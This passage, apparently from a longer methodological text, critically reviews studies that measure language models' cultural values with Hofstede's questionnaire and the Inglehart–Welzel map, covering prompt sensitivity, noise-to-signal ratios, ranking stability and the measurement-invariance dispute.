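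The gap reflects a difference between cultures only if the samples match in everything else. Hofstede illustrated this with a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave an earlier edition to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in Sharjah. Fischer and Al-Issa were surprised that the students' averages differed from Hofstede's published scores for the Arabic-speaking region. Those scores came from 141 IBM employees around 1970, so the two samples also differed in age, occupation and generation. Hofstede wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between his country scores but "cannot be expected to replicate" the scores themselves. He thought the useful comparison was among the seven groups of students, where Syrians scored highest on power distance and Egyptians lowest.

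A model that answers as itself has no matched sample, because it has no age or occupation and researchers cannot find people who resemble it in everything but nationality. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page rules out using the questionnaire on a single country or to compare individuals, and tells readers that their personal scores "do not reveal your culture". A single model's score does not reveal a culture either.

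Each scoring formula subtracts one answer from another and adds a constant, C, so a model that chooses 3 for every question scores exactly C on all six dimensions. If the tester has set C to 50 throughout, the model appears to have moderate values, even though the 50 comes entirely from the tester. Scores also move in large jumps if a model gives the same whole-number answer each time it is asked a question. Changing its answer to question 7 from 2 to 3 adds 35 points, more than a third of the usual scale.

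Role-play avoids the matching problem. If the same model answers first as an average Egyptian and then as an average Japanese person, only the country in the prompt changes, and a tester can compare the gap between the two sets of answers with the gap between the countries. This tests whether the model knows how Egyptians and Japanese people differ, but it does not measure the model's own values.

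Even the differences between countries may be less reliable than Hofstede believed. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the six scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries and correlated the resulting country scores with the published ones. Adding the same constant to every country's score does not change a correlation, so this was a fair test of the differences. The correlations were only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Answers to the four questions on each scale also did not vary together from country to country, and limiting the sample to female students aged 18 to 28, who were much better matched, hardly helped. Earlier replications, many of them with other questionnaires, had come closer to Hofstede's original pattern, so the problem may lie more with the 2013 questions than with the dimensions. Michael Minkov, who wrote the manual with Hofstede, said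 in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that Hofstede's model "rests partly on faith".

So a model that misses the published scores on this questionnaire has failed a test that thousands of human respondents also failed. The published scores also change. According to the *Frequently asked questions* page of The Culture Factor, a consultancy that works with Hofstede's dimensions, the American score for individualism fell sharply after a revision. A model that had seemed too collectivist for an American before the revision could look well aligned after it, even if its answers stayed the same.

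### Early results with three regions

Masoud and colleagues did not know the constants used to calculate the published scores, so they compared only rankings. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and checked whether each model put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each dimension. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when every pair of regions is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed.

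When the models answered as people from the three regions, the average over the six dimensions was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. GPT-4 scored no higher than 0.33 on any dimension, and a random order scores at least 0.33 half of the time, because three regions can come in only six orders. These scores are too weak to support Masoud and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 showed "a unique capability to adapt to cultural nuances", particularly Chinese ones. The results show that none of the models could reliably rank three very different regions on Hofstede's scales, though given what Gerlach and Eriksson found, the questionnaire may be partly at fault.

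### Twenty countries in the middle of the scale

Sukiennik and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They tested five American models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and five Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V2.5 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They had each model answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages, and ran every combination three times. They then converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100 and compared them with the published scores.

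The models' scores were near the middle of almost every dimension whichever country they played, while the human scores varied widely. India was the best-aligned country by simple distance, but its published scores are close to the average of all 20 countries, so a model that plays every country in much the same way will get India nearly right by accident.

Some of the bunching could come from the conversion. The power distance formula can produce anything from −240 to 240 before the constant is added. If a tester rescales that range to 0 to 100, two countries 100 raw points apart end up only about 21 points apart, even if the model has separated them correctly. The published human scores have not been rescaled this way. A tester who finds a model in the middle should therefore look at the raw answers before concluding that it treats all cultures alike. It would be better evidence if the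 model had chosen the middle options in those answers, a pattern Wightman and colleagues found in two of the newer models they tested.

To correct for the pull of the average, Sukiennik and colleagues introduced a "deviation ratio". As printed, its formula divides a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country, so a model that always gave the global average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99; Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored slightly above 1; and the other 15 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh last at 0.59. If the ratios follow this formula, the models described those 15 countries less accurately than the global average would have. However, the paper's text describes the numerator as the model's distance from the global average. Under that definition, a model could raise its ratio by moving away from the average in the wrong direction,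 and a score of 1 would have no special meaning.

By this measure, both American and Chinese models were closer to the United States than to China. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as that unpaid internships should be banned. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries do.

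Six out of six would be unlikely by chance if the dimensions were independent, but one statement could count towards several of them. Negru and colleagues also used only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, then stretched the scores to fit the human scale. This method shows which way the models differed but not how often they agreed. The two studies may both be right, because one asked models to play other people and the other asked for their own opinions, and a Chinese model could lean towards Chinese values by default and still give a better imitation of an American.

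### Models built for India

Developers in several countries are building models for their own populations, often by training an existing model further on local languages. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this brings a model closer to local values. They compared six models made for India (7 to 24 billion parameters) with six global ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3.1.

When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were further from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was, so the average American's answers would have been a better guess at Indian values than any Indian model's. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the Indian models only 6% closer to India on average, against about 20% for the global models. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which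 is in the same direction as India. One Indian model, Sarvam-M, got closer to India than the United States is under some prompts, but the Mistral model its developers built it from was closer still.

The map compresses ten questions into two numbers, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared full distributions of answers. They took 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. For each question they measured the similarity of two sets of answers as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then calculated

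$$nCAD = \frac{Sim(model, India) - Sim(model, US)}{1 - Sim(India, US)}$$

The score runs from −1, fully American, to 1, fully Indian. If a model's similarity is 0.4 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, the score is −0.2 divided by 0.5, or −0.4. No model leaned significantly towards India when the prompt was in English and named no country. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was built on.

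One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which is closer to the American responses but far more one-sided, so the model only roughly reflects American opinion. Low alignment with Indian opinion is not necessarily a fault on a question like this.

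Further training on Indian text did not reliably add cultural knowledge either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about India, Mistral got 81% right and Sarvam-M 79%. Across four such pairs, only one Indian model improved on the model it was built on, from 50% to 53%. Every model did better on 20 questions about the United States, but that finding is less informative than the paired comparisons because the American questions may just have been easier. In another experiment, 115 Indians wrote short texts on subjects such as a favourite festival, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic. The groups had only 24 to 36 people each, but the result suggests that the gap on the map also affects ordinary use.

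Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found a similar result in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. As Google's Gemma models improved in a language, their answers matched national responses to the World Values Survey more closely, but OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models showed no consistent pattern.

### The case for shared dimensions

The strongest argument for an etic standard is that some errors only become visible when a tester compares many societies. Someone in Delhi talking to a fluent Hindi chatbot could notice odd opinions, but could not have told from the conversation that the chatbot's values were further from India's than those of the United States were. Finding that out required asking the same questions in both countries.

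*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of this kind. It tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GLM families on 160 World Values Survey questions. The models answered as members of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, such as women of a certain age in Jordan, and the researchers compared these answers with those of the real groups. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, wider internet access and better-rated governments, and less accurate for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The main pattern also appeared in a second international survey with different questions.

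In the survey, 90% of Jordanians put security ahead of freedom, whereas 70% of Americans chose freedom. Asked in English to answer as Jordanians, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave freedom a probability of 100%. Jordanians could have found this error themselves, but discovering that such errors become more common as national income falls requires comparing countries. The correlation doesn't show that poverty causes the errors, and some of the difference may come from how much people within a country agree. For example, over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, so a model that spreads its predictions over several options will do badly on that question.

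The human data are also hard to match. The World Values Survey interviews national samples of adults, including people who would never sign up to label data for a technology company. It records how many people hold the minority view, which a handful of annotators cannot estimate. Because the questions stay the same, a tester can ask them of next year's model and see whether its position has changed, provided the human scores and the formula stay the same too.

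Harris tested etic categories by whether they could predict, and Inglehart and Welzel (2011) accepted a similar test in *Exploring the Unknown*. They used a general model of modernisation to predict where all the countries likely to join the next wave of the World Values Survey would fall on their two-dimensional map of values. They expected some error because events and institutions peculiar to a country also affect its values. Correct predictions would support the map as a description of human societies, but would not by themselves show that it predicts how people receive a chatbot's advice.

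Shared dimensions also let researchers check whether a remedy for one country helps or harms the others. When Jian and colleagues gave the models a group's real answers to related questions, accuracy usually rose and the differences between countries shrank. For GLM-4-9B, the spread in accuracy between countries, relative to the average, fell from 4.9% to 2.6% with the simplest method of choosing those questions. Asking in the local language was less dependable. Qwen2.5 switched to a 79% preference for security when it answered for Jordan in Arabic, but in four of the eight models tested, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which replaced the English-speaking countries as the best served, so the inequality remained.

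## Testing whether a model's position is stable

A model's position on a values map depends on its answers to a short list of questions, and those answers may change when a tester rewords a question, reverses the options or asks again. In the worked example above, a model was 2.68 units from an imaginary country. If a friendlier prompt can move it almost as far, that distance is poor evidence about culture. A tester therefore has to check whether a position is stable before interpreting it.

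### Three assumptions behind a cultural score

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions they found in earlier studies. Stability is the assumption that a cultural score reflects the model rather than the design of the test. Extrapolability is the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's point of view. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and Mistral Large.

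One test of stability used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life. It varied two things that should not affect a model's answers: whether the list of options began or ended with "very important", and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

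This benchmark is fairly easy to exceed because a national figure summarizes many people's answers and can take any value, whereas a model that gives a single answer to a four-point question can only move in steps of 0.33. That explains some of the size of the shifts, but readers of a study that used only one format would still have mistaken a format effect for a cultural difference.

A second experiment tested for preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs with opposite values, for example one individualist letter and one collectivist letter, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points had little effect (at most 0.09). Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, and changing the model's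 role had an effect of 0.37 on the same preference.

Khan and colleagues' prompts differed in more than the job title, although they call the change of role trivial. Unlike the career coach and the job applicant, the hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could reasonably make a forward-looking letter more attractive. The results from reversing the options are cleaner evidence of instability, because reversing a list doesn't change the question.

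To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They then grouped countries with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set of them. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. The human data showed much the same pattern, so the result is not specific to language models. Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to measure different things, and a country's power distance score should not predict its indulgence score. If a model matches Ghana on individualism, that does not show that it matches Ghana on the other dimensions.

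The steerability test had models answer as people from 15 countries and compared their answers with those of real people from each country. One prompt told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answers. With this prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and those of the country it was playing was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. A second prompt, which software had optimised using half of the questions and their real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing that country.

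Some of this gap may come from comparing single answers with national figures. In a country split between the two ends of a scale, every citizen is further from the national average than most other countries' averages are. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 is easier to interpret, because it shows how much the prompt affects a claim that a model "cannot" represent a country.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar dependence for questions from the World Values Survey. Asking a model to forecast how people in a country would answer brought it closer to their real answers more consistently than telling it that it, or the user, came from that country. A forecast tests cultural knowledge, so a tester who switches to this prompt to get a steadier result can no longer make the same claim about the model.

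Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out one answer option can produce a striking result. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people from different countries, and reported that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan's team asked similar questions about 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When the scale included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

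The appropriate format for testing GPT-4o's values is the one closest to the decision the model will make in use, because neither a forced choice nor a question with a neutral option shows what it "really" values. A forced choice may make a tiny tendency look like a hierarchy. If the model can choose a neutral option, its answers may not show a tendency that would matter if a hospital made it rank patients.

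### Comparing noise with the differences between models

A tester also needs to know how much instability is too much. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, proposed a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of a model and a question:

$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{seed} + \sigma_{prompt}}{\sigma_{models}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary when only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in the model's choice of words) changes. The second measures how much they vary when the prompt is reworded. The divisor measures how far apart the models' average answers are. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, and the pair fails.

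Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between seeds and by 0.9 between wordings, and the models' averages differ by 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, which fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, they will sometimes cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(0.09 + 0.81) / 1.0, or about 0.95, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum because it is stricter.

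They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and small open models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5, on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each model answered with ten seeds and with 30 wordings of the instructions, which described it in terms such as "an average human being" or "a typical person" and had a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Refusals invalidated three of the 120 pairs of a model and a question. Of the remaining 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1.

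The choice of formula affects this count. Applying the root of summed squares to Nguyen and Ahmad's published figures turns about 12 of the 49 failures into passes. One of these is Qwen2.5-7B's answer on happiness, whose ratio falls from 1.26 to about 0.93. Roughly a third of the pairs still fail, so the problem remains without the stricter formula, though it is less widespread.

The divisor is a more serious problem. Nguyen and Ahmad label it "culture", but it measures the spread between models, not between cultures. Suppose three models average 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 on a question, each with total noise of 0.15. The standard deviation of the averages is 0.1, so all three models fail with a ratio of 1.5, even though each model's answers hardly vary. If the tester adds a fourth model that averages 9, the divisor rises to almost 2 and the first three models pass with the same answers as before.

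A high ratio therefore means that the test cannot distinguish between these models on that question. The test may still show whether a model is closer to Ghana or to the United States, depending on how large the noise is relative to the gap between the two countries.

The effect of tone is easier to interpret because it needs no divisor. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B as much as 2.41 units on the map, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between actual countries. Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11. The larger commercial models were not always steadier. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, although both received the same prompts, and the researchers could not establish why.

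A passing ratio can also hide variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a ratio of 0.57, partly because the models as a group differed widely on that question. Yet it answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the first wording. Its ratios are also minimums, because Anthropic's API has no seed setting and the calculation counts its variation between seeds as zero.

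A model's position can be stable without being a valid measure of a culture. Qwen2.5-3B passed the stability test on all ten questions, but its position on the secular-rational axis was 3.96, too high to fit on the researchers' chart of 88 countries.

Despite the noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, were in the half with self-expression values when the tone was neutral. So the evidence supports a general lean toward self-expression values on English questions much better than it supports any one model's exact coordinates.

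### A steady ranking with moving scores

The models' ranking may stay the same even if their scores change. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GYROval* with 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and several Russian models. GYROval consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Its two axes run from sacred to secular values and from obedient to emancipative values, which favour personal choice, equality and having a say. No answer counts as correct, and a model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side.

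The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work. They place the model in one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging another person's behaviour. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every condition gives the same order. Random rankings would give an average W of 1 divided by the number of conditions, so the W for two languages is not directly comparable with the W for seven themes.

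| What changed | Conditions | W expected by chance | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All eight figures are higher than 95% of random rankings would produce. They are easier to compare after conversion to the average rank correlation between two conditions:

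$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. For roles on the sacred–secular axis, this gives (4 × 0.51 − 1) / 3, or about 0.35, which is a weak correlation. For language on the same axis it gives 0.79, and for temperature 0.99. A perfect score was not achievable for roles and themes, because each role and theme has its own scenarios and these add some noise. By the researchers' estimate, the order across roles on the sacred–secular axis had 62% of the stability that was possible, and the order across themes had 95%.

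The scores themselves still changed a great deal. Averaged over all the models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of more than 20% of the scale. By theme, the share ranged from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. Models can keep their order while all their scores change if most of them move in the same direction by similar amounts.

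However, some models moved much more than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 0.071 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.461. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle of the table changed rank a lot. T-Lite went from 19th to 4th between roles on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the other axis.

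These results justify saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the emancipative option more often than GPT-5, which stayed in the bottom quarter on that axis in every role. They don't justify treating 8th and 12th place as different, or quoting a score without the roles and themes that produced it. They also can't show whether any model answers like people in Ghana, since only models answered the scenarios.

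Whether such figures count as stable depends partly on what they are compared with. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Filip Trhlik and colleagues that found an average W of 0.66 across five contexts of use and concluded that its rankings did not reliably hold across them. GYROval's figures for roles are in a similar range, but Didenko's team judged them against chance, while Trhlik's team judged its own against near-perfect agreement. Trhlik's models were also much more alike, so small changes could reorder them.

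Another weakness of GYROval could make the ranking look steadier than it is. The researchers could identify the secular or emancipative option by its wording in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. They never swapped the order of the options in the main test. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look emancipative in every role, theme, language and temperature. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers kept no record of its size or which models it covered.

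GYROval also used only one prompt template and did not vary the tone, so it does not contradict the finding that tone can move Mistral-7B across the map.

### Forced choices and open answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about religion or abortion do not give it a list of numbered options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on ten questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered as a married 52-year-old man in Germany, Bangladesh or the United States who had higher education. The study compared four ways of asking: the original options, the same options reversed, an open question that told the model to take a clear stance, and an open question that invited it to "feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o then matched the open answers to the survey's options.

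Format strongly affected some results. With partial credit for near misses, Llama's match with Americans rose from 47% with the original options to 76% with the freest format. The same change reduced DeepSeek-R1's match with Germans from 89% to 75%. Reversing the options raised Mistral's match with Bangladeshis from 57% to 76% but lowered GPT-4's match with Americans from 74% to 49%.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models show stronger cultural alignment when testers do not force a choice. The evidence from the World Values Survey is weak. In English, an open format had the highest partial-credit score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but two of the four formats were open, so chance alone would produce this result in about half of the combinations. The Bengali results can't add much, because three of the four columns in the published table repeat the English results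 for Bangladesh, shifted by one place.

Their results on Hofstede's dimensions favour open answers more clearly, since only the open formats produced statistically significant correlations with the ranking of a country's six scores. But the open version also changed the question from one the model answered for itself, in the role of a German, to one that asked its opinion of a statement about what is important "for the Germans". The improvement may have come from asking about Germans in the third person, as it did with forecasts.

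Open answers preserve information that a forced choice removes. In the open formats, around 5% of the answers for Germany and up to 7% of those for the United States did not fit any option, mostly on God and abortion. One reply said that abortion should be left to the woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones, which is a recognisable position but has no obvious number on a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". All the answers for Bangladesh fit an option, and Kabir and colleagues found no such replies for the Philippines either. They suggest that these replies reflect German and American values. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the evidence covers only three or four countries and ten questions.

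Someone still has to score an open answer. The human reviewers in this study often found it hard to place a hedged reply on a ten-point scale, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, readily gave it a number. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers' in about 96% of a sample of 200, but on the most contested questions it was partly making the forced choice that the tested model had avoided.

Open answers can be inconsistent with each other too. Rystrøm and colleagues, who also used open prompts and a model judge, found that the models' answers were less consistent than repeated samples of real survey responses, particularly outside English.

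Different formats may not measure the same thing. Didenko and colleagues summarise the STONIC project, in which researchers compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with the values in their free responses to situations. Across 14 models, the median within-model correlation was 0.04. They also cite a study by Meyer and colleagues, which found that people who agree with a set of statements usually disagree with the reversed versions, but models tended to agree with both. Tests that use agree-or-disagree questions should therefore include reversed statements, because otherwise a model's tendency to agree may be mistaken for a value.

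### Checks to run and report

For the chatbot in Ghana, a tester could word the instructions ten ways, using at least two tones, and show the options in both orders, which makes 20 versions of the test. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such a plan in advance, because a tester who can choose among 20 results afterwards can usually find one that suits the client.

Each version also needs repeated samples, perhaps five, at the settings users will have. More repeats are no substitute for more versions. In GYROval, most models gave almost the same answer every time at temperature 0, so 6,750 responses from one model gave only about as much information as 225 separate observations. Repeating a question thirty times with the options in the same order also does not correct for any preference for the second option.

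The tester should count refusals separately for every question and wording. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, on which countries differ sharply, in all 30 wordings. Scoring a refusal as a middle answer assigns the model an opinion it did not express. Nguyen and Ahmad did this, only as an illustration, for the one question that AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, had refused completely. The model's nearest neighbours on the map were then in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

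Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make a model's answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to avoid refusals, and the median noise-to-signal ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording. Researchers can vary the instructions around a survey question, but they should keep the question itself as the human respondents saw it.

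They also advise leaving out questions with a ratio above 1. If a map needs all ten answers, dropping any question leaves no position to report, so the tester would have to present the remaining questions one by one.

If all ten answers are usable, the tester averages the repeats within each version and calculates a position for each of the 20 versions. An uncertainty region is an outline on the map that contains most of these positions, for example 19 of the 20. The report should give this region along with the average position, and state in how many versions the chatbot was closer to Ghana than to the United States. If it was closer to Ghana in all 20, the exact coordinates matter little for that conclusion, but if it was closer in only 12, the tester has not shown which country the chatbot is closer to.

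## Testing whether the dimensions mean the same thing everywhere

A chatbot may score closer to Ghana than to the United States in all 20 versions of a test and still not share Ghanaian values. These distances are informative only if the survey questions measure the same trait in both countries and something comparable in the chatbot. When researchers compare groups of people, they call this condition measurement invariance. It requires each question to relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group.

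### A false gap between two equal groups

Specialists in psychological measurement describe a person's answer to a survey question as

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{trait} + \text{error}$$

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much deference a person thinks a boss deserves. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept captures anything that raises or lowers a whole group's answers, regardless of each person's trait level. The error is chance variation, which averages to about zero in a large sample.

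Suppose groups A and B both have an average trait of 5, and the loading is 1 in both. In group A the intercept is 0, so the average answer is 0 + 1 × 5 = 5.0. In group B the translator chose a milder word for "obey", so people agree more readily, the intercept is 0.8, and the average answer is 5.8. A researcher who compares the averages will report that group B is more deferential, although the two groups are equally deferential. A larger sample doesn't help, because the extra 0.8 affects everyone in group B. If a chatbot then answers group A's version with 5.8, it will seem to share group B's values, but group B would have averaged 5.0 on that version.

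Loadings can differ too. If the loading is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, two people whose traits are 2 points apart give answers 2 points apart in group A and 1 point apart in group B.

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an introduction to the subject for political scientists, distinguishes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

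| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions are clearly related to the trait | No numbers yet, but the groups may share the trait |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' averages |

The article's example comes from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 60 countries what is essential to democracy. Three questions were meant to measure an authoritarian idea of democracy, in which religious authorities interpret the laws, the army takes over from an incompetent government, and people obey their rulers. These questions failed at the configural level, and in some countries a loading had the opposite sign. One reason may be that, when asked about obedience, some respondents think of submitting to a dictator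 and others think of keeping the law, which a democracy needs to last.

Researchers detect a false difference between groups by comparing the questions with one another. If group B's scores on one of four questions about deference are 0.8 too high, that question stands out from the other three. But if a habit of polite agreement raises the scores on all four by 0.8, and the questions have equal loadings, no invariance test can distinguish group B from a group that is actually more deferential.

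### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Alemán and Woods applied these tests to the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map in 2016, using survey data from 1981 to 2014. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, quotes their conclusion that the scores are mostly not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, says that in his own earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer, there was so much non-invariance that his statistical models never reached a solution.

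Alemán and Woods also tested Welzel's emancipative values, a newer index developed from the self-expression axis. It combines twelve questions on personal autonomy, reproductive choice, gender equality and the people's voice in decisions. They tested it in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones. Sokolov extended the test to all ten, and the index failed at the configural level. In every zone, at least one question had almost no relation, or a negative one, to the component it was meant to measure.

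Only the "choice" component passed, across all the survey's countries, under a looser test that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts. This component covers the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Abortion and homosexuality are also two of the ten items behind the map, so they are among the best supported for comparing countries.

Welzel and his colleagues say these tests are the wrong ones for their indices, though they do not deny that the indices fail them. According to Sokolov, *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2016) argued that the indices describe societies, not personalities, and that individual errors largely cancel out in a national average. It also argued that the indices are formative. A reflective measure assumes that one hidden trait causes all the answers, so the answers should go together, whereas a formative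 measure is a total. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can add up from beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more of one don't drink more of the others. Welzel and Inglehart would judge such a total by what it predicts, and they report that their indices explain 60% to 80% of the variation in many indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance across some 100 countries.

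Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) also argue in *Non-Invariance* that a failed invariance test does not prove a difference in meaning. If nearly everyone in a country gives God the highest possible rating, the answers hardly vary, so they can't rise and fall with the answers to another question. The loadings will then differ from those in a country with mixed opinions, even if people in both countries understand the question identically.

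Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statisticians already have methods for answers crowded at one end of a scale, and that Welzel's team had not justified calling the indices formative. Their most important objection is that a researcher can't show that an index predicts democracy across countries without comparing countries' scores on it, and the dispute is about whether those scores are comparable.

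Sokolov explains that individual errors may cancel out in a country's average, but an error shared by the whole country does not. Two countries with equally favourable opinions could have averages close to 4 and 3 if people in one prefer the ends of a four-point scale and people in the other avoid them. If the same habit affects several questions, it also makes them appear more closely related across countries than they are. In Sokolov's simulation, such errors could double a correlation. In the one real case he could correct, though, the correlation between pro-choice values and willingness to fight for one's country changed only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.44.

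Bratt's study of trust is the best evidence on how much the dispute matters in practice, though it covers only Europe and its neighbours. He compared plain national averages with scores corrected for differences in loadings and intercepts, using 546,954 interviews from 39 countries in the European Social Survey. In each round of the survey, the two correlated at 0.98 or higher across countries. But for political trust in Belgium over time, the correlation fell to 0.79.

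Bratt also found a case that the invariance test missed. During the pandemic, nine countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned. Yet the test showed slightly fewer differences between countries in that survey round than in the rounds before and after. We would expect this if the absence of an interviewer lowered all the answers together.

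So Welzel's side is right that failing the test doesn't show that people understood the questions differently. But Bratt's result shows that scores may not be comparable even if they pass. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, similarly accept that a narrow use of the tests can mislead, but not that finding the expected correlations rules out bias. *The mismeasure of culture* attributes the tests' strictness to their original purpose of selecting individuals fairly, for example for jobs, and argues that comparing societies is a different task.

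The critics are still right that a total can hide differences in the answers behind it. One country may reach a given emancipative score because its people accept divorce, and another because its people want imaginative children. A model could match that score with a third set of answers. These differences may not matter for predicting how democratic a country is, but they matter a great deal for judging whether a chatbot's opinions resemble those of its users.

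### Objections to Hofstede's dimensions

In *Hofstede’s Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences*, McSweeney questioned whether national cultures exist as uniform causes of what people do, and called Hofstede's research a "triumph of faith". Critics also commonly complain that employees of one company, IBM, most of them well educated and well paid, cannot represent a nation. Hofstede's reasoning about matched samples partly answers this, because it requires employees who are alike in everything but nationality, not typical citizens. But a difference between two countries' IBM employees doesn't show that the same difference exists between their farmers.

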